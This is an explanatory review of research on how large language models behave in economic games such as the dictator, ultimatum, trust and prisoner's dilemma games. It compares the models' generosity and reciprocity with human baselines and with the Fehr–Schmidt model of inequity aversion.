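# Reciprocity and fairness of language models in economic games

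## The games, what they measure and how people play them

Economic games are experiments in which people make simple choices about money under fixed rules. Economists use them to study fairness, trust and cooperation because they think a choice that costs the chooser something reveals more than an answer to a questionnaire. The practice goes back at least to 1950, when Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood had two colleagues play the prisoner's dilemma. Since 2022, researchers have had large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same games.

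In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another, who has no say. People give away about 28% on average. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the game, but most of them usually gave half.

That difference is hard to interpret, because giving half could come from something like generosity or from a rule that equal shares are the correct answer. It can't be reciprocity, because the other player has done nothing yet. Telling these explanations apart takes several games, and it helps to know exactly what each one lets a player do.

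### Dividing a sum: the dictator and ultimatum games

A dictator who cares only about money keeps the whole sum, since the recipient can't refuse the split or reciprocate later. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, therefore treat the dictator game as a pure measure of concern for others.

The 28% figure comes from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study, which averaged the results of many earlier experiments with quite different set-ups. Dictators give about half as much when even the experimenter can't see their choices, and people tend to give a smaller share when the sum is larger. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a public record of replications, Zhang and Ortmann rechecked Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust with one exception. Dictators give significantly less if they may also take money from the recipient,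 so some of them probably give to avoid making the worst available choice.

People give less in the dictator game than they say is appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou report that people most often name the equal split as the appropriate one, though less often when the dictator had to work for the money. In actual play, people give a bit over a quarter. A model that gives half therefore matches what people say is appropriate.

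The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests a division of the 100 dollars, and a responder accepts or rejects it. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and nothing otherwise. A selfish responder accepts even one dollar, because rejecting it would leave them with nothing, so a selfish proposer who foresees this offers one dollar and keeps 99.

People do not play the ultimatum game this way. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that the average offer was 40.4% and that responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Werner Güth and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 1982, and one of their responders turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. Average offers vary widely between studies: 21 participants in Peru offered 26% of a 160-dollar sum, and 11 in Japan offered 51% of a 50-dollar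 one. The size of the sum explains little of this variation. Going from the smallest stake in the data to the largest, relative to national income per head, lowers the predicted offer by less than six percentage points.

Rejections vary more from study to study than offers do. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* compares two groups of responders, one of them Kenyan farmers. Nobody in either group accepted an offer of zero, and almost half of the farmers rejected an offer of 30%.

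The 12-point gap between the proposer's average of 40 and the dictator's 28 roughly reflects fear of rejection. Oosterbeek and colleagues describe proposers as both caring about fairness and expecting low offers to be rejected. But the two averages come from different people under different procedures, so the gap shouldn't be taken as a measurement of that fear.

### Lending to a stranger: the trust game

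Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. Two strangers, a sender and a receiver, each start with 10 dollars. The sender passes any part of the 10 to the receiver, and the experimenter triples it. The receiver then returns any amount they like. For example, if the sender passes 5, the receiver gets 15. If the receiver then returns 6, the sender finishes with 11 and the receiver with 19.

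A selfish receiver returns nothing. A selfish sender expects that and sends nothing, so both finish with the 10 dollars they started with. If the sender had passed everything, the pair would have had 40 dollars between them instead of 20.

The usual human figures, with senders passing about 50% and receivers returning about 37%, come from the work of Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin. An early version, *Cultures of Kindness*, covers 84 replications in 29 countries, with averages of 50.9% sent and 36.5% returned. *Trust games* (2011) extended the data to 162 replications and more than 23,000 participants.

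The 37% is a share of the tripled amount, not of the amount sent. On average, a sender passes 5.09 dollars, and the receiver gets about 15.27 and returns about 5.57, so the sender gains less than fifty cents. Trusting a stranger therefore roughly breaks even at typical human rates of return, and the sender loses money if the receiver returns less than one third of the tripled amount.

Larger and more representative samples give similar numbers, but the return rates are calculated differently. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, ran the game with 7,236 people, in samples matched to the adult populations of six countries. Senders passed 60% and receivers returned 34%. Kovacs and colleagues present this as close to the earlier averages, but they count the receiver's own starting 10 as money available to return, and Johnson and Mislin do not. If the sender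 passes 5, the receiver gets 15 and has 25 in total. Kovacs and colleagues' 34% of 25 is 8.50, while Johnson and Mislin's 37% of 15 is 5.55. A model's "return rate" could use either denominator, so one has to check which before comparing it with these figures.

### Cooperating or not: the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, gave each player 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the other got 0. Defecting scores 10 instead of 8 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the other player defects. A selfish player therefore defects whatever they expect the other to do, and two selfish players end up with 5 each when they could have had 8.

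People who play the prisoner's dilemma once cooperate about 37% of the time, according to the meta-analyses that *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) uses as a human baseline. This is the least reliable of the baselines, because cooperation depends heavily on the payoffs. *Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) analysed 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. In one-shot games, risk, meaning how badly a lone cooperator does, best explained the differences in cooperation. The temptation to exploit a cooperator mattered more when the same two people played a fixed number of rounds. Mengel wrote on LSE's business blog that people mostly fail to cooperate because they worry about being the sucker, not because they are greedy. Experiments by Gächter and co-workers suggest that people also cooperate more when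 the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection is larger.

The model studies do not all use the same payoffs. In Affonso's version, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, and when only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Mutual cooperation therefore gives three times as many points as mutual defection, compared with 1.6 times as many in Akata and colleagues' version. In Affonso's game, a lone cooperator also raises the pair's total from the 2 points of mutual defection to 5. In Akata and colleagues' game, the total stays at 10, and points only move from the cooperator to the defector. One would expect people to cooperate more in Affonso's version, and a model's cooperation rates in the two games are not directly comparable.

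Most model studies repeat the game, often for ten rounds, and tell the players how many rounds there will be. By backward induction, selfish players then defect in every round, even though a player can punish a defection in the next round. They defect in round ten because no round follows it. Both players know this in round nine, so nothing they do then can change what happens in round ten, and they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one.

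People don't play this way at first, though they drift towards it. Affonso cites final-round cooperation of 10 to 20% in human experiments. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalysed the raw data of five experiments with 340 participants and found that in most set-ups last-round cooperation was close to zero or soon fell to low levels, so 10 to 20% looks high as a baseline for people who have had some practice.

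Experienced players learn to cooperate as long as the other player does, up to some round, and then to defect for the rest of the game. With more experience they switch earlier, but in games of eight or ten rounds they also cooperate more in round one. Early cooperation followed by late defection is normal human play and need not involve kindness. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that a selfish player can do well by cooperating for a while if the opponent might not be a rational, selfish player.

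### Telling the motives apart

Four motives recur in this literature. Altruism is giving to another at a cost to oneself, whatever the other has done or can do. Inequity aversion is a dislike of unequal outcomes, whether one is behind or ahead. Positive reciprocity is rewarding kind treatment, and negative reciprocity is punishing unkind treatment, both at a cost to oneself. Unlike altruism and inequity aversion, both forms of reciprocity require some history between the players.

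Reciprocity also differs from the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would wish to be treated, whatever the others have done. If another player has just defected, a reciprocator defects in return, while a follower of the golden rule who would want to be forgiven cooperates.

No single game isolates all of these. The dictator game excludes reciprocity, because the recipient doesn't act before or after the split, but it can't separate altruism from inequity aversion unless the dictator gives away more than half. An altruist might give away 70 of 100, but someone who only dislikes inequality would not, because the recipient would then have more.

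A responder who rejects an 80–20 split in the ultimatum game may be giving up money to punish a greedy proposer, which is negative reciprocity, or may be averse to inequity and prefer that both players get nothing. One way to separate the two motives is to compare how often responders reject the same split when a person chose it and when a lottery did. Nobody has been unkind in the lottery, so those rejections come from dislike of the outcome, and any additional rejections when a person chose the split are negative reciprocity.

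In the trust game, the money a receiver returns can likewise reflect generosity as well as positive reciprocity, and there is a well-known way to separate the two. In 2004 James Cox had people play the trust game and also dictator games with matching stakes, in which no one could expect a return or owe one. In a hypothetical example, a receiver gets 15 dollars because a sender passed 5, and returns 6. A second person, who starts with the same money under the rules of the game, gives 4 to a partner in the sender's position. Only the 2-dollar difference counts as reciprocity, because people would give the other 4 anyway.

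In Cox's data, 41% of people in the receiver's position passed money on even though they had no favour to repay. A later experiment by Nava Ashraf and colleagues had the same people play all the versions. According to Johnson and Mislin, it found that unconditional kindness affected returns about ten times as much as reciprocity did. Kovacs and colleagues found a weaker pattern in the same direction. How much a person gave in the dictator game explained about 10% of the variation in what they returned, more than any other factor, but reciprocity also mattered, particularly after small transfers. The split between kindness and reciprocity is not settled. FORRT's *How to identify trust and reciprocity* lists a 2026 replication by Drucker and colleagues that reproduced one of Cox's findings but not another.

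Much of the money people return in a trust game is not repayment, and the same may be true of models. A model that returns a third of the money has shown reciprocity only if it gives less when nobody has sent it anything.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, researchers usually measure how often a player cooperates after the other player cooperated and how often it does so after the other defected. A large difference shows reciprocal behaviour but not necessarily a reciprocal motive, because a selfish player can also gain by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection while rounds remain. The final round is a clearer test of motive, since cooperating there can't bring any later gain.

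### Putting a number on inequity aversion

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard formula for inequity aversion in 1999. For two players it is:

U = own payoff − α × (shortfall behind the other) − β × (lead over the other)

U is how much the player values an outcome. At most one of the two subtracted terms applies, since a player can't be both behind and ahead. The weight α measures how much the player minds being behind, and β how much they mind being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, less than one and no larger than α, so people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. A purely selfish player has α = β = 0.

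Suppose the proposer in an ultimatum game keeps 80 out of 100 and offers 20, which leaves the responder 60 behind. With α = 0.5, accepting is worth 20 − 0.5 × 60 = −10 to the responder. Rejecting leaves both with nothing and is worth 0, so the responder rejects. An offer of 30 is worth 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10, so the responder accepts it. The cut-off for this responder is 25. A selfish proposer who knew that would offer 25, which might look fairly decent even though the proposer doesn't care about fairness.

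For a dictator with β = 0.6, the same 80–20 split is worth 80 − 0.6 × 60 = 44, keeping all 100 is worth 40, and an even split is worth 50, so this dictator gives half. With β = 0.4, keeping everything is worth 60 and the even split is still worth 50, so the dictator gives nothing. The formula predicts that dictators give half when β is above 0.5 and nothing when it is below. To produce the human average of 28, 56 people in every 100 would have to give half and the rest nothing. Real dictators often give amounts in between, so the formula is at best a simplification of what they care about.

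In the prisoner's dilemma, inequity aversion can produce behavior that looks exactly like reciprocity. With Akata and colleagues' payoffs, defecting on a cooperator is worth 10 − β × 10, which is less than the 8 from mutual cooperation once β exceeds 0.2. Cooperating with a defector is worth 0 − α × 10, which is always worse than the 5 from mutual defection. So a mildly inequity-averse player cooperates with someone they expect to cooperate and defects against someone they expect to defect. But the formula contains only payoffs, so it can't explain sensitivity to intentions. An 80–20 split gets the same U whether a greedy proposer or a coin toss produced it.

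### How a language model plays

Researchers have a model play one of these games by turning the game into text. In Akata and colleagues' method, which Affonso also follows, the prompt begins with the rules, written as one sentence for each combination of choices ("if you choose this and the other player chooses that, you win so many points"), and the number of rounds. It then lists what each player chose in every earlier round and how many points each won, and ends with a question about which option the model chooses now.

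A program sends this text to the model, records the answer, and adds the result to the history. It then sends the full text again for the next round, because the model has no memory of earlier rounds beyond what the text contains. The opponent can be another model, a copy of the same one, a person, or a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

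Researchers usually replace the names of the moves with neutral letters such as J and F, because the moral connotations of "cooperate" and "defect" might influence a model's choices. Affonso draws the letters at random for each game and shuffles their order, in case a model prefers one letter or the option it sees first.

A model's choice is easy to identify when there are two options, but harder when it writes a paragraph about how to divide ten dollars. Einwiller and colleagues let each model answer freely, then had the same model convert its answer to a fixed format recording how much it kept, how much it gave, or whether it refused to play. They discarded refusals and malformed answers. This method takes little effort, but if a model misread its own answer, no one else would be checking.

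The last step is to ask many times, because models pick each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much, and at the common value of 1.0 the same prompt can produce different choices. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral wordings of the dictator game and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model and condition. Affonso ran each pairing five times for sixteen mostly smaller models, but ran nine of the most capable models only once against each fixed opponent. Affonso acknowledges that this makes the estimates for those nine less precise.

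Researchers use these repetitions in place of the many participants in a human experiment, but the answers vary for different reasons. People differ from one another, and the average of 28% combines people who gave nothing with people who gave half. A hundred answers from one model are more like one person answering a hundred times with no memory of the earlier answers. They vary because of chance and wording, so a tight cluster at half shows that this model consistently gives half and is not evidence that a population agrees.

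The models also play for points or hypothetical money. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded human experiments without real money from their meta-analysis, so the 40% offer in the ultimatum game comes from people who played for real money.

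## Giving in the dictator game

The first dictator-game experiments on language models offered a choice between two fixed splits rather than letting the model divide the money freely. Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model older than ChatGPT, several such games from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In one game, the dictator gets 400 either way and only chooses whether the other player gets 400 or 750. In the original study, 68% of people chose 750. The most capable version of GPT-3 generally picked whichever option had the larger total. Weaker versions nearly always picked the first option, which was also the selfish one, so they may have been selfish or may just have tended to pick whatever came first.

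In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, divide the money. It tended to give away half, which is more than people give. Brookins and DeBacker interpreted this as a preference for fairness.

### Eight models and many small changes

Einwiller and colleagues tested how much such results depend on the details of the prompt. Their default set-up was 10 dollars and the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." (A system prompt is the standing instructions a model gets before the user's message.) They then tried eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, changing one of these at a time. Four of the system prompts were blank or very short, and four were longer ones from the chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Grok and Gemini. The amounts included numbers with 20 decimal places, and the units included several currencies, litres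 of water and kilograms of rice.

Most of the eight models, including Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 70B, were small or already old when the study appeared in November 2025. The results therefore don't show how the best models of that time would behave.

DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split when the wording, amount or unit changed. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. Qwen tended to keep more for itself. Einwiller and colleagues plot the answers but report no averages, so it's hard to say how much more than half the generous models gave.

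Qwen's apparent selfishness may reflect arithmetic errors rather than a preference. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2026), a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size played a more complicated dictator game, in which both players start with some money. It calculated the payoffs correctly in only about 5% of trials, compared with 96% for Llama 3.1 70B. Since Einwiller and colleagues had each model interpret its own answers, a model that is bad at arithmetic could have made mistakes both in answering and in interpreting its answers.

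Gemini was among the least consistent models. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although these are the same currency. Concern for the other player's money wouldn't explain this difference. Gemini also gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people tend to give a smaller share as the sum grows.

The short system prompts made little difference to any model except Mixtral. DeepSeek's longer prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama markedly more generous, and Grok's prompt did the same for Gemini, GPT and Llama. Claude's prompt had no significant effect. The result for Llama is doubtful, because Einwiller and colleagues also say its splits hardly change with the system prompt.

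### Why inequity aversion can't explain giving more than half

Fehr and Schmidt's formula can account for the even splits, since it predicts that any dictator with β above 0.5 gives half. It can't account for larger gifts. Suppose a dictator with 100 dollars gives away x, and x is more than 50. The dictator is then behind by 2x − 100, so α, the weight on being behind, applies:

U = (100 − x) − α × (2x − 100)

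Once the dictator has given half, giving another dollar leaves the dictator with one dollar less and widens the gap by two, so U falls by 1 + 2α. Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least zero, so U always falls. If the dictator divides $100 and α = 0.5, U is 50 after giving $50 and 30 − 0.5 × 40 = 10 after giving $70. For any α and β they allow, the dictator gives at most half.

Even without their assumption, the formula can't produce a gift of 70, because a player with α below −0.5 likes being behind so much that they give away everything.

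The formula also implies that the size of the sum doesn't affect the best share, since multiplying the sum by 1,000 multiplies every U by 1,000. So the formula doesn't explain why Gemini becomes more generous with larger sums either.

If an inequity-averse model gives half a hundred times out of a hundred, its β is above 0.5, but these splits can't show whether it is 0.6 or 0.9. They also can't show whether the model is inequity-averse or follows a simple rule of giving half.

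### Altruism, a safe answer, or no use for money

Einwiller and colleagues mention several possible reasons for the generosity, including biases from training, a lack of self-interest or goals, and reliance on fairness as a safe answer. They think these are hard to isolate. Altruism is another possibility.

The safe answer is a better explanation for giving half than for giving more. Niszczota and Antoniou found that people rate the even split as the most appropriate choice when a language model makes the decision. Compared with decisions made by a person, participants rated giving everything away as somewhat more appropriate and the even split as slightly less appropriate. A model that had picked up this attitude might be slightly more generous, but it would still mostly give half.

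A chatbot also has no obvious way to spend ten dollars. A player who cares nothing for their own payoff and even slightly about the other player's gives away everything. One who cares about neither payoff but prefers equal outcomes gives half. Having no use for money is therefore consistent with both the even splits and the largest gifts. It would also mean that the gifts aren't altruism as economists define it, because the giver gives up nothing it values.

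One way to separate these explanations is to change what a gift is worth. Suppose the experimenter multiplies each dollar the dictator gives before the recipient gets it. An inequity-averse dictator with a high enough β gives until the two payoffs are equal. If the experimenter triples the gift, that takes only 25 out of 100, since both players then have 75. An altruist gives more when a dollar does more good. Four simple players would give these amounts out of 100:

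| Player | Each dollar given becomes 50 cents | Each dollar given stays 1 dollar | Each dollar given becomes 3 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a rule of giving half | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Inequity-averse, β = 0.7 | 67 | 50 | 25 |
| Altruist who values the other's dollar at half of their own | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Cares about the other and has no use for money | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Real givers would change their giving less abruptly than this, so the direction of the change matters more than the exact amounts. An inequity-averse dictator can give more than half when gifts lose value before reaching the recipient. The limit of one half applies only when the recipient gets exactly what the dictator gives, as in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment.

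In *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, Dodivers and Rafai (2025) repeated Brookins and DeBacker's experiment with a multiplier on donations. They concluded that GPT-3.5 gives half because half is a focal point, a number that stands out, and not out of fairness. Altruism explained the choices of the more advanced GPT-4o better than inequality aversion did.

The conclusion about GPT-3.5 is a little less certain, because some altruists also give half regardless of the multiplier. For example, a dictator would do this if they cared equally about both players and each player's utility were logarithmic in money.

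A 2026 revision of Horton's paper provides some independent support for the GPT-4o result. Horton, Filippas and Manning tested newer models on the fixed-split games, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek favoured the larger total, while Llama 3 70B was more selfish. The same Llama model often gave away more than half in Einwiller and colleagues' experiment, so its generosity seems to depend on whether it divides a sum freely or picks one of two options.

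### Newer models with a reason to keep the money

If models give money away because they have no use for it, they should give less when an experimenter supplies a use. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, came close to testing this. They told ten models to answer as if they were human, promised payment in cash, and pointed out that giving the receiver as little as possible would earn the most money. The sums ran from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees, and they collected about 300 answers per model for each sum. Six of the models gave away these average shares, in percent:

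| Model | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 46 | 43 | 47 | 47 |
| GPT-5.1 | 46 | 39 | 13 | 27 | 47 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 23 | 25 | 13 | 17 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 10 | 1 | under 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | under 1 | 0 | under 1 | 0 | under 1 |

Two of the model names may be wrong. Polachek and colleagues say they queried Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, not Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.1.

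None of the ten models gave away more than half of any sum on average. GPT-4o and the older GPT-4 gave nearly half even after reading how to earn more, so the lack of a stated goal can't fully explain their even splits. A rule of giving half would explain them better. GPT-3.5 gave only 6 to 21%, so whatever made it give half in Brookins and DeBacker's experiment did not do so under the new instructions.

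DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers), gave almost nothing. It may have been following its prompt, which practically recommends giving nothing, rather than acting out of self-interest. DeepSeek's chat model gave close to half under Einwiller and colleagues' neutral wordings. Since the two studies used different models and different prompts, we can't tell whether the model or the prompt explains the gap.

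As the sum increased, the share GPT-5.1 gave fell from 46% to 13% and then rose to 47%. Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly half in every answer at 20, 200 and 200,000 rupees, and exactly a fifth in every answer at 2,000. No fixed α and β can produce these results, because the formula predicts the same share at every sum. The pattern also doesn't look like people's tendency to give a smaller share of larger sums. The models are probably reacting to something about the particular numbers in the prompt.

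### Giving the model a character

Researchers can also tell a model what to care about. Phelps and Russell's *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023) had GPT-3.5 play the one-shot dictator game with prompts describing an altruistic, cooperative, competitive or selfish player. Horton and colleagues gave the newer models they tested one-line instructions such as "You only care about your own payoff", and the models followed them almost perfectly. So a model's default giving is only one of many behaviours it can produce. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) studies what drives giving inside a model, using two prompts that differ only in the words "generous" and "selfish".

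Describing a person works much less well than stating a preference. Ma gave GPT-4o and open models from four families a random age, gender, education, income, occupation and personality type, and had each character play the dictator. The characters mostly gave nothing or half. Among people, about 36% give nothing, 17% give half, 5% give everything, and the rest are spread over other amounts.

Ma also checked whether 14 factors, such as gender, income and friendship with the recipient, changed giving in the direction found in human studies. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human direction on 10 factors and GPT-4o on 2. Most models gave more to a friend, or to a stranger they would meet afterwards, and less when the rules also allowed taking. Ma suggests that training meant to remove stereotypes may have weakened the link between a character's background and its choices in models like GPT-4o.

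In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering gave more when the experimenters induced sadness, as people do. Other models responded less consistently.

A model that tries to imitate people may also misjudge how generous they are. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) compared GPT-4's predictions with the results of 94 dictator-game conditions played by people. People gave 30.6% on average, and GPT-4 predicted more. A model with this bias would give more than an ordinary person even if it tried to act like one.

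## Offers, rejections and punishment in the ultimatum game

A proposer's offer in the ultimatum game can reflect generosity, fear of rejection, or both. A proposer who offers 40 out of 100 may want the responder to have 40 or may expect a smaller offer to be rejected, and the offer alone isn't enough to tell which.

Having the same player also play the dictator game helps, because anything they add to their dictator gift is a reaction to the responder's veto. Someone who gives 10 as a dictator and offers 35 as a proposer has added 25 for strategic reasons. The comparison is much less informative about a player who gives half as a dictator. They already give more than almost any responder insists on, so they have no reason to add anything, however well they understand the threat of rejection. It would be strange for a player to offer less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, because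 the veto can only make a low offer riskier.

### The lowest offer a responder accepts

Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives an exact figure for how much a proposer has to offer. Suppose the offer is s out of 100, and less than half. The proposer keeps 100 − s, so the responder is behind by 100 − 2s. With α as the weight on being behind, accepting is worth this much to the responder:

U = s − α × (100 − 2s)

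Rejecting is worth 0. The responder therefore rejects whenever U is negative, which rearranges to:

s < 100α / (1 + 2α)

The cut-off is 0 for a selfish responder, 25 for α = 0.5, as in the earlier example, and 33 for α = 1. It stays below 50 however large α gets, so the responder always accepts an equal split. A responder whose cut-off is s has α = s / (100 − 2s), so the Kenyan farmers who rejected offers of 30% of the sum must have had an α above 0.75.

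A proposer with β below 0.5, who would give nothing as a dictator, offers exactly the responder's cut-off if they know it, while one with β above 0.5 offers half. In practice proposers don't know the responder's cut-off, so a selfish one has good reason to offer somewhat more than the typical cut-off.

### Offers from six models

In early experiments, language models seemed to play the ultimatum game fairly similarly to people. Gati Aher and colleagues reported in 2023 that then-recent GPT models reproduced the usual human results when they played the roles of many different named people. Later studies of more models have found less consistent results.

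Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and five open models play both roles. The open models had between 3 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and mostly ran on an ordinary laptop. Araujo and Uhlig varied the sum (10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 dollars), whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the opponent was a person or another AI. They ran each model about 50 times in each of the sixteen conditions.

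As proposers, the models gave a split and a reason for it. As responders, they gave the lowest share they would accept, without receiving an offer. The table shows each model's averages in percent. The last column applies the cut-off formula to the average, so its values are approximate.

| Model | Share offered | Lowest share accepted | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8 | 0.2 | 0.00 |
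| Gemma 3 27B | 23 | 12 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 33 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44 | 10 | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 47 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 | 36 | 1.3 |

Araujo and Uhlig sort language models' answers into three modes. In "Spock mode" the proposer keeps nearly everything and the responder accepts nearly anything. In "human mode" the model favours fair splits and turns down low offers. In "altruistic mode" the proposer gives away more than half.

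The same model can make very different offers in different conditions. Llama 3.3 70B offered around 90% of $10 when it played for itself against another AI, and 20% or less when it advised a person. Its average offer of 44% was close to the human figure of 40%, but it rarely offered what an average person would.

The size of the sum also affected offers. Each tenfold increase lowered the average offer by about 5 points for the DeepSeek model and Mistral, 9 for the larger Llama and 13 for the smaller one. It raised Gemma's offers by about 6 points and made no difference to GPT-5 mini's. The sum and who was playing together explained 84 to 94% of the variation in offers from four of the models. These models are therefore consistent within a condition, but their generosity changes from one condition to the next.

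### Why a proposer would offer more than half

Inequity aversion can't explain why a dictator or a proposer would give away more than half. Fear of rejection could in principle explain the proposer's offer. Araujo and Uhlig read the reasons the models gave and found that many treated rejection as the main danger and recommended giving up more money to avoid it. In one case, Mistral advised a person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI. In the abstract of a revised version of their paper, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection.

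If so, the models judge that risk badly. No responder who fits the formula rejects an equal split, so offering 90 is no safer than offering 50. Some of the reasoning was also confused. For example, some models appealed to tit-for-tat in a single-round game. Others described a generous split as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy. Araujo and Uhlig count this among the loose or mistaken uses of game theory, but it is technically right, because any split is a Nash equilibrium if the responder would reject anything less. However, a selfish responder wouldn't carry out that threat.

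Araujo and Uhlig also warn that the reason a model gives may not be what produced its number. The wording of the task is another possible cause. The prompt said that the player had 10 dollars "to distribute", and the answer form had one box for the amount to keep and another for the amount to "distribute", so a small model could easily put too much in the second box. Confusion over the wording can't fully account for the result, though, because Mistral's explanation was clear about who would get the 9 dollars.

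The largest offers may be specific to these models. *Is AI Becoming More Human?* (Gu, 2026) repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini, and all five offered between 30 and 47% on average. Gu attributes the chatbots' move towards human norms to training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that the same kind of training makes models too generous. Both explanations are guesses, because neither experiment compared a model before and after that training.

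### What the offers cost

Araujo and Uhlig calculated what share of the available money proposers missed out on. They assumed that a human responder accepts offers of 25% or more and rejects anything less. For AI responders, they used the model's average minimum acceptable offer as the cut-off. A proposer can therefore get at most 75 out of 100 from a human. A proposer who offers 40 keeps 60 and forgoes 15 of the 75, or 20%. A proposer who offers 20 gets nothing and forgoes all 75.

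Playing for itself, Llama 3.3 70B lost about 96% of the available money because it gave nearly everything away. GPT-5 mini, which made the lowest offers, lost only 8% against other AIs but 60% against people, who would reject many of its offers. When GPT-5 mini advised a person, it lost more than 90% against either opponent. The result for AI opponents is probably an artefact, because the model offered them less than 2% on average and the calculation treats an offer just below a cut-off of under 1% as a complete loss.

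Gu's five chatbots gave up between 25 and 63% of their possible earnings. Not all of this is a mistake. The average human proposer, who offers about 40%, gives up 20% by the same measure. Real responders also don't all have a cut-off of 25%, and a proposer who can't tell a tolerant responder from a strict one is wise to leave a margin. The measure exaggerates the waste in offers between 25 and 50%, but is much more convincing for offers above half.

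### Comparing offers with dictator gifts

Araujo and Uhlig's models didn't play the dictator game, so we can't tell how much of their offers came from generosity and how much from strategy. Polachek and colleagues had the same ten models play both games. They borrowed the design and wording of a 2011 experiment by Steffen Andersen and colleagues in villages in Northeast India, where 916 people played for sums from 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. Polachek and colleagues added a 200,000-rupee sum, told the model that it already had either no money or 493 rupees, and asked each question 150 times.

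These are the average shares across the five sums, in percent:

| Model | Given as dictator | Offered as proposer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 3.3 | 18.8 | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4 | 37.4 | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1 | 45.3 | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.1 | 24.9 | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | +3.7 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0 | 36.7 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8 | 1.5 | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 34.7 | −11.5 |
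| GPT-4 | 48.8 | 22.5 | −26.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6 | 5.1 | −29.5 |

Only five of the ten models offered more as proposers, and one of those five, GPT-3.5, offered less at the largest sum. Polachek and colleagues conclude that the other five don't understand the strategic difference between the games.

Another possible explanation is the wording of the prompts. Both recommended the smallest possible offer, but the ultimatum prompt also included a lengthy argument that a responder who wants money should accept any positive offer. A model that simply followed this argument would offer less as a proposer than as a dictator. That would also be a failure of strategic reasoning, but a different one, because the model would be relying on the prompt instead of considering how the responder might react.

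A variation of the ultimatum prompt supports this reading. Polachek and colleagues repeated the instruction to answer as a human near the end of the prompt, which raised Kimi's offers by about 30 points, Opus's by 21 and GPT-4's by 15. Kimi's increase was as large as the difference between the two games. The repetition lowered Sonnet's offers, which were then exactly 30% in every answer.

The five positive differences aren't stable either. GPT-5.1 offered 30 points more than it gave as a dictator when the sum was 2,000 rupees, but only 1 point more when the sum was 200,000. Nine of the ten models offered less when told they already had 493 rupees, with GPT-4 and Kimi lowering their offers by about 15 points. Andersen and colleagues found no significant effect of wealth in people.

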